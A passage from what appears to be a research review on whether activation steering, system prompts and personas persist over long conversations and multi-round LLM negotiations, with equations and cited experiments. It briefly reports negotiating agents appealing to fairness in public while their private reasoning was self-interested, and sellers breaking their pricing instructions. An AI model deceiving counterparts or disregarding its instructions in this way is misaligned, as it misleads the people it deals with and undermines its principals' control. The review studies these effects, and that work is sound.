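For the effect to grow, evidence from many messages has to add up. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose a model in which it does. They treat a trait as a hypothesis whose probability the language model updates by Bayes' rule: the log odds after seeing evidence equal the log odds beforehand plus the weight of the evidence. Steering changes the starting odds, and examples in the conversation supply the evidence:

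log o = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here o is the odds of the trait, meaning the probability that the model shows it divided by the probability that it doesn't. The constant b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. Steering strength is m, and each unit adds a to the log odds. N is the number of examples in the context, and γ sets how much they count. The exponent α makes each further example count for less than the one before, and is unrelated to the α used elsewhere for steering strength.

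The steering term is a straight line because Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model represents the trait along one direction in its activations, and that the log odds rise at a constant rate along it. Adding m units of the vector then shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the context. Log odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)), so log odds of 0 mean 50%, 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%.

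They tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements. Each question followed up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They varied the number of exchanges and the steering strength separately, fitted the four constants to the average answers, and predicted the answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. Across five personas, the predictions correlated with the model's actual answers at 0.98 on average. The correlation was 0.97 or 0.98 for Qwen, Gemma and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, but fell to 0.87 for traits that Llama-3.1-8B already tended to show.

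This is strong evidence that examples and steering combine roughly as the equation says, because the experimenters controlled both. The test was less demanding than the figure of 0.98 suggests, since most of the strengths left out of the fitting lay between strengths that were included. The equation failed at extreme strengths, where answers approached chance. Bigelow and colleagues did set steering against context, and found that a model steered away from a persona needed more examples before adopting it. They did not test whether another party's messages count as evidence in the same way as examples.

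The trait and its absence are equally likely when the log odds are zero. Setting a·m + b + γN^(1−α) = 0 and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

A crossover exists only if the evidence works against the combined effect of steering and the starting odds. The correlation between predicted and observed crossover points was 0.97.

### An extension to bargaining

The numbers in this illustration are invented, and they extend the equation to a setting that Bigelow and colleagues didn't study. Suppose agent A's log odds of bargaining generously are −1 without steering, and a vector applied on every turn adds 3. Each hostile message from B is evidence against generosity, with γ = −1 and α = 0.5. After N hostile messages, A's log odds are

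3 − 1 − √N = 2 − √N

This reaches zero after 4 messages, and from then on A is more likely to be ungenerous. Doubling the steering gives 6 − 1 − √N, which reaches zero after 25 messages. A 12-round negotiation has at most 13 turns, so the stronger steering would last until the end.

| Probability that A is generous | N = 0 | N = 4 | N = 9 | N = 16 | N = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, evidence against | 27% | 5% | 2% | 1% | <1% |
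| Steered, evidence against | 88% | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| Steered twice as strongly, evidence against | 99% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Steered, evidence in favour | 88% | 98% | 99% | >99% | >99% |

In the second row, steering adds 3 to the log odds in every column, yet the gap between the steered and unsteered A shrinks from 61 percentage points to 45, then 25, then 11. As with strategic masking, constant steering can look as if it is fading, but here the cause is the accumulated messages rather than the approaching deadline.

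The steering effect compounds if the steered A's generous messages, and B's warm replies to them, count as evidence for generosity instead of against it. The steered A's log odds then become 2 + √N. The unsteered A starts out ungenerous, so its messages and B's replies still count against generosity. After 4 messages, the probability of generosity is 98% for the steered A and 5% for the unsteered A, and the gap has grown from 61 points to 93.

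Even one steered message could affect later ones. If steering stops after a single generous message, A's log odds are −1 + √1 = 0, so the next message is as likely to be generous as not. That message then becomes further evidence, whether or not it is generous.

Real offers are amounts of money, not a choice between generous and ungenerous, and A may also change them for strategic reasons.

### Back to the default persona

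Steering could also fade because the model returns to its usual behaviour. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play characters such as HAL 9000 for more than 100 rounds. The models played the characters less and less faithfully, and their answers came to resemble those of the same model with no character assigned. This happened faster when users asked for help with tasks than when they interviewed the character. Negotiation is also a task, so a steered trait might fade quickly there too. However, a negotiation stays on one subject, while the task conversations in the study moved between recipes, travel plans and other topics.

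Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the activations of three open models as they answered as themselves and as they played a wide range of roles. For each model, they subtracted the role-playing average from the average when it answered as itself, which gave a direction that measures how close the model is to its trained persona as a helpful assistant. The models stayed near that persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in philosophical discussions about AI and in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users. A model therefore doesn't return to its default in every long conversation.

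The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on this axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position. If steered generosity worked like this, B's last demand would matter more than the total number of demands. However, the latest message depends on the conversation before it, so earlier messages may still have an influence.

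If a steered model drifts back toward its default persona, some traits should fade more than others. In Llama 3.3 70B, the traits most similar to the default persona included *generous*, *patient* and *diplomatic*, and the least similar included *petty* and *sarcastic*. Steering toward hostility might therefore fade sooner than steering toward generosity, though this is a conjecture. *Patient* here describes a manner, not a discount factor as in bargaining models.

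### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. They measured how far a model's next-token probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, their reference for keeping to the original goal. With D as the divergence at turn t, their model is

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g pulls D down when it is high and up when it is low, D hovers around an equilibrium. In simulated customer-service conversations, the divergence did stay within a fairly narrow band, and restating the goal on turns 4 and 7 lowered its average by 6% to 12%.

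The evidence for a pull toward equilibrium is weaker. Dongre and colleagues plotted each change in D against its current value and interpreted the downward slope as a restoring force. But if D varied at random around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and the slope would be −1. Without reminders, the fitted slopes were between −0.96 and −1.43. With reminders, one was −2.44, which taken literally implies that the swings in D keep growing. The estimated equilibrium for Llama 70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

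In a longer experiment on newer models, *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models play a student with ADHD. The average score on a symptom scale from 0 to 54 fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns, without levelling off. Leins and colleagues point out that the two experiments measured different things. They add that a customer-service conversation may keep bringing up the customer's goal, whereas later messages in their experiment did not restate the persona. Bargaining resembles both, because every offer brings up the money again but later messages may not remind the agent to be generous.

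### The pull of the other model

Where an agent's behaviour settles may depend on its counterpart. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates between models and represented each message as a point, with similar texts close together. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last messages ended up in a region characteristic of that model, which Ko and Geiping compare to an attractor, a state toward which a system tends to move. When it debated a different model, its last messages usually ended up between its own region and its partner's. Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the model's own endpoint and 1 is its partner's.

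Some of this movement may be due to chance. If a model's debate with its own copy happens to end unusually far from the partner's region, an ordinary debate with that partner will look like movement toward that region.

Models' wording and opinions did not always change together. Ko and Geiping assigned one side to support a policy and the other to oppose it. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften toward neutrality. Grok came to write similarly in both roles, but its stances stayed apart. A negotiator could likewise pick up its counterpart's tone without conceding any money.

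### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these mechanisms could operate at once, but a bargaining experiment could test their different predictions. One test is to add neutral small talk from B. If attention decays, an instruction to be generous should lose influence as the small talk accumulates. Under the belief-updating equation, the instruction's influence should change little, because small talk is not evidence for or against generosity. Neither mechanism implies that the effect of a vector applied on every turn would fade.

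Doubling the steering strength would help distinguish belief updating from bounded drift. Suppose that, in a simple version of bounded drift, sustained steering adds $10 to A's offer each turn and half of the previous turn's effect carries over. The effect is $10, then $15, then $17.50, and it levels off at $20. Doubling the steering doubles each of these amounts but doesn't change how quickly the effect levels off. In the belief-updating illustration, doubling the steering delayed the reversal from 4 messages to 25.

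The equation counts examples without regard to order, so one hostile message from B should have the same effect whether it comes first or last. If the latest message dominates, the hostile message should have more effect when it comes last.

To test self-reinforcement, an experimenter could steer one agent toward generosity and another toward greed for a single turn. Their later offers should become similar if the pull back to default behavior is strong, but stay different if the steering reinforces itself. Replacing the steered messages with neutral ones, while keeping the same offers, would show whether the wording had kept the later offers different.

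The choice of counterpart can make these tests ambiguous. If a steered agent bargains with an unsteered copy of the same model, the counterpart's style is the agent's default, so a return to the default would look identical to a pull toward the counterpart. Pairing the agent with a different model whose usual style differs clearly from the agent's default would distinguish the two effects.

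## Does steering last in long conversations outside bargaining?

In conversations of 5 to 100 turns, the effect of a system prompt often fades, sometimes within a few turns. A steering vector added on every turn usually keeps its effect for longer, but it can make the model repeat itself. When the user and the steering push the model towards opposing values, it usually expresses the value it already tended towards. These experiments count a user's message and the steered model's reply as one turn.

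### A user who pulls the other way

A steered negotiator faces someone who wants something else, and Liscio and colleagues built a similar opposition into conversations about everyday and workplace decisions. Five of their ten scenarios set self-direction against security, for example when someone considers leaving a stable job for freer but less predictable work. The other five set universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, against power, for example when a team must decide whether to share information that gives it an advantage. The researchers prompted Gemma 4 31B to play the user and push a specified value. The assistant was Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B.

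They steered the assistant in four ways:

- a system prompt
- a system prompt plus reminders, which another model triggered when a reply drifted from the target value
- a fixed steering vector, added throughout every reply
- an adaptive vector, which became weaker when the activation already pointed toward the target

The study tested each steering method on both values in a pair, with a user who pushed in the same direction as the steering and with one who pushed against it. In three more conditions, the assistant was not steered. Across three models and ten scenarios, this gave 570 configurations, each run five times with ten turns per run.

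After each reply, the software processed the conversation again without the vector, and a classifier scored the assistant's activations for both values. The scores therefore reflect what the assistant wrote, not the vector itself. Each turn's overall score is the score for the value the model favours by default minus the score for the opposing value.

Neither the ten-turn average nor the net drift (the last score minus the first) is enough on its own to show whether steering lasts. A score of 2.3 followed by nine scores of 0.3 averages 0.5, the same as ten scores of 0.5, but the net drift is −2 in the first case and 0 in the second. The classifier's scores are also imprecise, especially for power, where they correlated at only 0.24 to 0.30 with the labels in its test data.

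### Which value comes out ahead

Without steering, all three models favoured universalism over power and self-direction over security. When only the user pushed a value, the assistant tended to follow. When the user and assistant pushed in opposite directions, the average score stayed on the side of the value favoured without steering in 39 of 48 cases, whether the user or the assistant pushed toward it. The belief-updating equation predicts this result if the two pushes are about equally strong, because they cancel out and leave the baseline bias.

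This count doesn't show that steering failed. Suppose an agent normally offers $40 out of $100, and steering toward generosity raises the offer to $48. If we count every offer below $50 as a win for the baseline, the baseline wins even though steering raised the offer by $8. The 39 cases were counted by a similar rule, based on which side of zero the average falls and not on how far steering moved it.

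The bias toward self-direction was stronger than the bias toward universalism, and the baseline won most clearly in the self-direction scenarios. Liscio and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with the strength of the bias, which is plausible, but two pairs of values are too few to establish it.

### How the effects changed over ten turns

One reversal happened even though the system prompt and the user both pushed the 8-billion-parameter Llama toward power. The assistant moved toward power for three or four turns, then began to move back, and by turn 7 it was expressing universalism again.

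In a second case, a system prompt pushed Qwen toward self-direction while the user pushed toward security. Qwen's score fell from 2.10 on the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 by turn 2 and stayed there. This drop is less dramatic than it looks, because the first user message was the same in every condition and the user started pushing toward security only on turn 2. Qwen also began strongly and then fell back when nobody had steered it.

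We can estimate how much of the fall was a loss of steering by subtracting the drift of an unsteered assistant facing the same user. Qwen's net drift was −1.96 with the system prompt and −1.18 without it, so the effect of steering shrank by 0.78. The larger Llama fell less in the same condition, from 1.13 to 0.40, but its drift without the system prompt was only 0.03. Its steering effect therefore shrank by 0.76, about as much as Qwen's. The smaller Llama's steering effect grew by 0.20.

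The table shows this difference for the conversations in which both sides pushed against the model's bias. Negative numbers mean the effect of steering shrank between turns 1 and 10. Another model rated coherence from 0 to 100, and unsteered replies to the same users scored about 80 for Qwen and 93 for the Llamas.

| Model and target value | Change in effect, system prompt | Change in effect, fixed vector | Coherence, system prompt | Coherence, fixed vector |
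|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, power | −0.02 | +1.37 | 82.6 | 61.1 |
| Llama 8B, power | −0.97 | +0.31 | 92.7 | 84.8 |
| Llama 70B, power | −1.18 | +0.20 | 92.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen 14B, security | −1.09 | −1.12 | 78.5 | 25.0 |
| Llama 8B, security | −1.16 | +0.57 | 92.8 | 28.5 |
| Llama 70B, security | −0.86 | +0.17 | 92.9 | 79.3 |

The scores varied a lot between scenarios, so the pattern matters more than any single number. The system prompt's effect shrank by about one unit in five of the six rows, while the vector's effect grew in five. In the vector's one exception, Qwen steered toward security, the steered assistant's score barely moved, but the unsteered assistant gradually followed the user toward security and closed most of the gap.

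The effect of system prompts also faded when both sides pushed toward the value the model already favoured, but by about half as much on average. The model's baseline bias therefore explains some of the fading, but probably not all of it.

### Steady traits, broken text

The vector's effect lasted, but it often made the text hard to read. When Liscio and colleagues steered Qwen toward security with the fixed vector, the share of sentences that closely repeated earlier ones rose from 9% to 74%. The system prompts failed less visibly, because the text stayed fluent while the value it expressed changed.

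Broken text can look like a stable trait, because a model that repeats itself gives the classifier almost the same text to score every time. In the four conditions where the smaller Llama fell into loops, its score changed by only 0.13 to 0.20 from one turn to the next, compared with 0.39 to 0.77 under the other methods.

Both Llamas became incoherent when steered toward universalism, which they already favoured, but stayed mostly fluent when steered toward power, so a model's bias doesn't explain which directions make its text incoherent. The effect of the vector's strength is more predictable. When the smaller Llama was steered toward security, coherence fell from 90.3 at α = 3 to 28.5 at α = 4 and 11.6 at α = 5. Going from 4 to 5 made the text less coherent but barely changed the average value score.

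*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports the same trade-off over 20 turns. Its experiments steered Qwen3-8B toward unrelated subjects, such as islands or mathematical operations, through a fixed series of follow-up questions. A model judged whether each reply included the subject at least minimally and whether it was at least somewhat fluent. The figures compare the start and end of 30 conversations per method.

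| | Includes the subject | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Standard vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Filtered vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |

With the standard vector, about half of the replies kept to the subject throughout, but by the end few of the replies were readable. With the system prompt, the replies were always fluent but increasingly left the subject out. The combined score fell for both methods, so it doesn't show that they failed in different ways.

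The filtered vector is the paper's own method. A standard vector can pick up anything that differs between the contrasting examples, such as their topic or length. The new method starts from the difference between the average activation for the target subject, μₜ, and the average across all subjects, μ. It then applies a filter P:

v = P(μₜ − μ)

The filter P keeps the directions in which examples of the target vary more than examples of other subjects. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately skewed the examples toward one topic, and the vector's score fell by 46% without the filter and 12% with it. A generosity vector built from stories about charity could similarly introduce talk of charity into a negotiation, and a filter might remove some of it.

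The filtered vector ended nine points ahead of the system prompt, a gap that could be chance with 30 conversations on five subjects. Its lead over the standard vector is too large to be chance. The results also show that steering can move a model away from its default, since unsteered replies included the chosen subject only 2% of the time. However, nobody in these conversations argued against the subject.

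### What the cache carries forward

Steering builds up in the cache, which may contribute to repetition when the same vector is added at every token. For each earlier token, the cache holds a key, which influences how much later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they take from it. On turn 20, the keys and values from a steered first reply still reflect that steering, and each new token also receives the vector directly.

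The 20-turn test kept the cache throughout, so it can't show how much of the damage came from stored activations and how much came from repetitive text in the transcript, which a model tends to continue even when it processes the text afresh. Rebuilding the cache from the transcript without the steering vector, then steering only the new reply, would separate the two explanations.

### Steering only where it is needed

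Another way to protect the text is to leave some tokens alone. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measures how far each activation already points toward the desired trait and intervenes only when this falls below a threshold m. If ρ is the measurement for a token and s is the target, the token's activation moves by

s − ρ, if ρ is below m, and 0 otherwise

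With m = 2 and s = 5, a token at 1 moves by 4 and a token at 3 doesn't move. A fixed vector would move both by the same amount. A related method moves a token below the threshold to the same distance above it, so the token at 1 would move to 3.

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a system prompt that told it to hide a mistake or dismiss people's feelings. They then steered it toward honesty or compassion on every turn while another copy of the model played the user. Honesty lasted through 5-turn conversations and compassion through 10-turn ones under the two selective methods and the fixed vector. With the fixed vector, though, the model repeated itself most, and its coherence declined over the 10-turn compassion conversations.

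These traits may have been unusually easy to maintain. Developers train chatbots to be honest and kind, so the vector and the model's default behaviour both countered the system prompt. Steering the same model toward dishonesty for ten turns would be a harder test of whether steering can override a default.

### Repeating the instruction

Steering on every turn doesn't have to use a fixed vector. *DIAL* trains a small add-on that encodes an instruction separately from the conversation and adjusts the model's activations at every token. Its training target combines the model's predictions with and without the instruction:

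p ∝ (p without)^(1−α) × (p with)^α

At α = 1, the add-on is meant to match the effect of an ordinary prompt. If that prompt makes a word ten times more likely, α = 2 makes it a hundred times more likely, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. An instruction stated once tends to lose influence as a conversation grows, but the add-on applies it again at each token. The paper reports that this gives the add-on an advantage in multi-turn conversations, although it was trained only on single replies.

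Reminders in the text are a simpler form of repetition, but they helped only sometimes in Liscio and colleagues' experiment. When both sides pushed the smaller Llama toward power, reminders cut its drift back toward universalism from 1.15 to 0.18. With security as the target, they cut the drift back toward self-direction by less, from 1.25 to 1.04, and they made no real difference in the larger Llama. The reminders came only after a reply that had drifted, so restating the instruction before every reply might work better.

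### A hundred turns of sarcasm

The longest of these experiments tested only system prompts. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, told three models to be sarcastic or to be cold and machine-like while still giving useful advice. Each model answered 100 scripted conversations of 100 turns, once in each style and once with no style prompt, for a total of 90,000 replies.

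A model judge scored the replies on seven-point scales. For the sarcastic style, Reani and colleagues averaged the scores for harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication. For the cold style, they used empathy and human-likeness. They then measured how far each reply was from the same model's default reply at the same point in the script.

| Average distance from the default | Sarcastic, early → late | Cold, early → late |
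|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

Sarcasm fell by more than half in DeepSeek and GPT but barely changed in the third model. Coldness faded in all three, though more slowly than sarcasm did in DeepSeek and GPT. Sarcasm faded more in conversations about finance than in those about entertainment, and coldness faded most in conversations about mental health.

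Two details of the method make the cause uncertain. The software kept only a sliding window of recent conversation, and the paper doesn't specify whether the style prompt always stayed inside it, so a model may have returned to its default because it no longer received the instruction. The judge was also given example ratings matched to the style and to the early, middle or late part of a conversation, which could have lowered its scores for late replies. Neither problem would easily explain why Gemini stayed sarcastic.

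Even in the models that changed most, the trait faded slowly relative to the length of a negotiation. Each agent sends six or seven messages in a 12-round game. At its average rate of decline over the 100 turns, GPT-4o-mini would lose less than 0.2 points of sarcasm over that many messages. But the system prompts in Liscio and colleagues' conversations lost much of their effect within ten replies, so the type of trait and the model probably matter more than the number of turns.

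None of the experiments with vectors switched the vector off partway through. They are evidence for sustained steering, but they don't show whether a vector applied only on one turn would affect the model's replies on the next.

### When the other side wants your money

The user in Liscio and colleagues' study argued for a value but gained nothing if the assistant agreed. In bargaining, a counterpart profits from every concession and can respond to a generous offer by asking for more. Scripted users can't adapt this way, because their next message is the same whatever the steered model writes. Steering that lasts for 20 turns against a script could fail quickly against a counterpart who exploits it.

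Among these tests, the game Among Us comes closest to a conflict of interests, because its impostors win by deceiving the other players. The honesty-steering experiments steered only the two impostors. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the method that moves activations to a target, and to 80% with the mirror method. Steering can therefore change who wins, even when the steered trait is a disadvantage. Part of the rise to 95% may come from the impostors playing worse in general, because that method also lowered the Llama model's scores on ability tests. But the other players' win rate also rose with a Qwen model whose abilities the same method had preserved.

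In Among Us, however, what an impostor writes largely determines whether the deception works. A negotiator can write something kind and still demand $70, and experiments that score only the text would miss this. A vector that controls tone well may also control offers poorly, because an offer is a particular number in a particular place. With the instruction removed from the prompt, *DIAL*'s strongest setting made Gemma 2 follow 73% of instructions about a whole reply, such as its length or format, but only 11% of instructions to put a particular word in a particular place. With ordinary prompting, the model followed 90% of these word-placement instructions.

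An average over ten turns makes sense for a conversation, but a negotiation ends when somebody accepts an offer. An effect as brief as Qwen's strong first turn could decide the whole result if the counterpart accepted the opening offer. A reversal by turn 7 wouldn't matter if the parties had settled in round three.

Repetition is also harder to interpret when the replies are offers. A model that writes the same sentence ten times has clearly broken down, but one that proposes $55 ten times could be stuck in the same way or holding firm.

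## Do instructions and training change what agents agree to over many turns?

Instructions and training can both change how a multi-round negotiation ends. Prompts that made agents angry or disagreeable nearly eliminated agreement, and talks often ended while offers were still changing. Changing the discount factor in the prompt moved the split in the direction theory predicts, but less than half as far. Most of these experiments measured the final deal, so they can't show whether an effect grew or faded during the negotiation. In one experiment, advice given only before the negotiation produced about half the gain of advice given throughout.

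### Telling an agent how patient to be

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over a contract that sets a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether its customers want about 80 units or about 40. The two sides take turns proposing contracts for up to ten rounds, and the prompt gives each side both discount factors.

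Liang and Xu computed the game's equilibrium as a benchmark, in which perfectly rational players learn from each other's offers. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, the models agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before any loss from delay. But they took more than twice as many rounds as rational players would need. After discounting for delay, 66.2% of the surplus remained, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. The loss was 25% when both discount factors were 0.9, and 39% when the buyer's was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9.

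The stated discount factors also changed who got the surplus:

| δ of buyer, seller | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.9 | 13% | 40.2% |
| 0.9, 0.4 | 91% | 70.9% |

The theory predicts that swapping the two numbers would move the buyer's share by 78 percentage points. It moved by 31, because all nine models stayed closer to an even split than predicted.

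Liang and Xu report that stated patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the split, but this is only 13.8% of the total variation in the buyer's share. The four factors in their calculation (patience, the model's capability tier, the buyer's type and who opens) together explain 15.4%. They left out which company made the model, although buyers averaged 40% of the surplus when OpenAI's models played copies of themselves and 70% when Alibaba's did.

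Because both agents know both discount factors, the experiment can't show whose behaviour changed. A buyer with δ = 0.4 may have become more eager to settle, or the seller may have demanded more after reading that the buyer was in a hurry. Hiding each side's discount factor from the other would distinguish these explanations. Liang and Xu say this hasn't been tested.

### Should the prompt tell the truth about patience?

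The discount factor in a prompt need not match how much the agent's owner actually loses from delay. A round between language models takes seconds, so an owner who loses little by waiting could still tell an agent to hurry. Liang and Xu call the discount factor in the prompt strategic patience and the owner's real discount factor economic patience. They kept the counterpart's prompted discount factor at 0.9, set the other agent's to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, and calculated what each result would be worth to owners with different real discount factors.

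When an owner's real discount factor was 0.9, putting that number in the prompt worked best on average for all nine models as sellers. As buyers, five of the nine did better with a lower number. With 0.7 in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini gained $278 and GPT-5-mini $234, which are large gains compared with the average surplus of about $1,560 implied by the game's costs and demand. The gains are puzzling because rational bargainers should do better when the other side believes they can wait. Negotiations ended slightly sooner at 0.7 than at 0.9, after 3.09 rounds instead of 3.39, but on average that saves too little to explain the gains.

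For sellers with a real discount factor of 0.7, exaggeration paid. Seven of the nine models earned most when the prompt said 0.9.

These gains are probably overstated. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so the calculated gain could never be negative, and some of it is luck. Their tests still show that the setting affected payoffs. The safest conclusion is that a stated discount factor changes the deal, but that its best value depends on the model and the role.

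Removing all mention of discounting lengthened negotiations to 4.02 rounds, from 3.39 in games where both sides had δ = 0.9. It made no detectable difference to the surplus the agents captured, measured before discounting. Mentioning discounting therefore seems to shorten negotiations even when the discount is small.

### What changes when agents can't write messages?

Liang and Xu also repeated the main experiment without free text, so agents could exchange only contracts and replies. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, the surplus captured fell from 95.4% to 92.8%, and negotiations took slightly longer.

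The average split barely changed, but some models shifted in opposite directions. Without messages, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer against its own copy rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's results also shifted toward buyers. Results for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro shifted toward sellers. The other five models showed no detectable change. Steering an agent's tone could therefore change the split with some models but not others.

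Messages were also a poor guide to intentions. A classifier found agents appealing to fairness in public while their private reasoning was self-interested.

Liang and Xu contrast their result with a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues (2026), in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that took part in 182,812 negotiations. In that competition, warm language was associated with better outcomes. The findings are compatible because the competition used open-ended dialogue, while Liang and Xu's agents exchanged formal contracts. Entrants also chose their own prompts, and those who asked for warmth may have written better prompts in other ways.

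### Angry buyers almost never accept

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, steered agents toward emotions. They used five older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and had each bargain with a copy of itself over 350 products. The prompt made each agent angry, fearful, sad, surprised, happy or neutral, which gives 36 pairings. In each round the seller named a price, and the buyer accepted, walked away or kept bargaining. These are averages over all the sellers' emotions:

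| Buyer | Agreed | Buyer walked away | Ran out of rounds | Discount from retail price | Length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 0.39% | 87.19% | 12.42% | 0% | 6.1 |
| Fearful | 3.52% | 54.91% | 41.57% | 17.4% | 13.9 |
| Sad | 6.35% | 59.12% | 34.53% | 10.0% | 11.8 |
| Surprised | 13.09% | 55.73% | 31.18% | 8.0% | 12.7 |
| Neutral | 15.33% | 56.94% | 27.73% | 8.6% | 10.6 |
| Happy | 28.91% | 30.27% | 40.82% | 10.1% | 13.6 |

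Half of these negotiations had no feasible deal. In the low-budget condition, the buyer's limit was 80% of the seller's cost, so any agreement would have broken one side's instructions. In the other half, the buyer could spend 20% more than the retail price. If every deal came from that half, happy buyers reached a deal about 58% of the time there, neutral buyers 31% and angry buyers less than 1%. The neutral rate is low for buyers who could afford the full price, and recent unsteered models nearly always reach a deal when one is possible. Anger might lower the deal rate less in a model with a higher neutral rate.

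The main prompts included an instruction as well as an emotion. Angry agents were told to "Respond firmly; resist aggressive discount requests; reinforce value." This advice suits a seller and makes little sense for a buyer, but the paper lists only one instruction per emotion. In a second version of the experiment, which kept the emotions but dropped the instructions, angry buyers agreed 0.41% of the time and happy buyers 28.9%, averaged over the sellers' emotions, so the instructions did not cause the difference. Pairs of neutral agents, whose prompts were the same in both versions, agreed 16.4% of the time in one and 18.7% in the other, which gives some idea of the variation between runs.

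Fearful buyers got the biggest discounts in the deals they completed, but they completed few. Those deals may have involved unusual products or unusually weak sellers. With GPT-4o-mini, sellers who reached a deal with a fearful buyer charged 4% less than their own cost on average, which their instructions forbade, so some of the fearful buyers' success came from sellers' mistakes.

### A concession slope that hides the timing

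Luca and colleagues also measured how quickly sellers cut their prices. If p₀ is the retail price and pₙ the seller's price after n rounds, their concession slope is

(1/n) × [(p₀ − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂) + … + (pₙ₋₁ − pₙ)] = (p₀ − pₙ) / n

The seller's concession per round averaged 0.127 of the retail price against angry buyers (0.131 elsewhere in the paper), 0.063 against neutral ones and 0.045 against happy ones. Luca and colleagues take this to mean that angry buyers get steep concessions but rarely reach a deal.

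The prices between the first and the last cancel out of the formula, so the slope depends only on the total price cut and the number of rounds. Angry buyers' negotiations were less than half as long as happy buyers', which raises the slope even if the seller gives up the same amount. Multiplying the average slopes by the average lengths suggests that sellers conceded only about a quarter more in total to angry buyers. The slope can't show whether an emotion's effect on prices faded, because a seller that makes its whole price cut in round one gets the same slope as one that spreads the same cut over an equally long negotiation.

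Expensive goods also dominate these figures. The products ranged from $6 groceries to a $12.5 million property. For every model, the reported fraction equals the average dollar concession divided by about $1.5 million, so the slopes mostly reflect bargaining over real estate.

The buyer's emotion affected agreement much more than the seller's, but the rules made this result more likely because only the buyer could accept or walk away. Deal rates still varied with the seller's emotion, from 5.95% with angry sellers to 17.98% with surprised ones.

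Anger seems to have kept its effect on acceptance in the longer negotiations. Among negotiations the buyer didn't abandon, angry buyers accepted in 3% and neutral buyers in 36%. If anger had worn off, these rates should have been similar. This evidence is rough, and the negotiations that angry buyers didn't abandon are a small and unusual group.

### Disagreeable agents that keep making offers

An agent may keep bargaining even if it refuses to agree. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) steered both the buyer and the seller with lists of adjectives. The disagreeable prompt described an agent with terms such as very unkind, very uncooperative and very selfish, and the agreeable prompt used the opposite adjectives. A third prompt expressed disagreeableness without the insults, describing an agent that is direct, sceptical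 of consensus and keener on efficiency than diplomacy. Each model bargained 100 times under each prompt.

| Negotiations ending in agreement | No personality | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Disagreeable, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |

The disagreeable GPT-4o agents still bargained, but they didn't accept offers. They moved away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, close to the 95% for agents with no personality prompt, and continued for about as many rounds. For DeepSeek, the figure fell from 88% with no personality prompt to 47% for disagreeable agents. This measure records only whether an offer moved, so a one-dollar concession counts the same as a hundred-dollar one.

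Keluskar and colleagues tested whether prompting an agent to be "disagreeable" has the same effect as telling it to refuse. They instructed some agents to keep proposing but never finalise a deal. Neither prompt led to agreement, but the agents bargained differently under each. Claude agents never moved from their opening offer under the instruction, but moved in 36% of negotiations under the disagreeable personality prompt. DeepSeek agents moved more often under the instruction (87% of negotiations) than under the personality prompt (47%).

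The neutral wording reduced agreement less than the insults did, but still cut it by more than half in all three models. Some of the drop with the insults therefore comes from loaded words such as "uncooperative", which almost amounts to an instruction not to agree. An experimenter who wants a tough negotiator that can still reach a deal should avoid such words.

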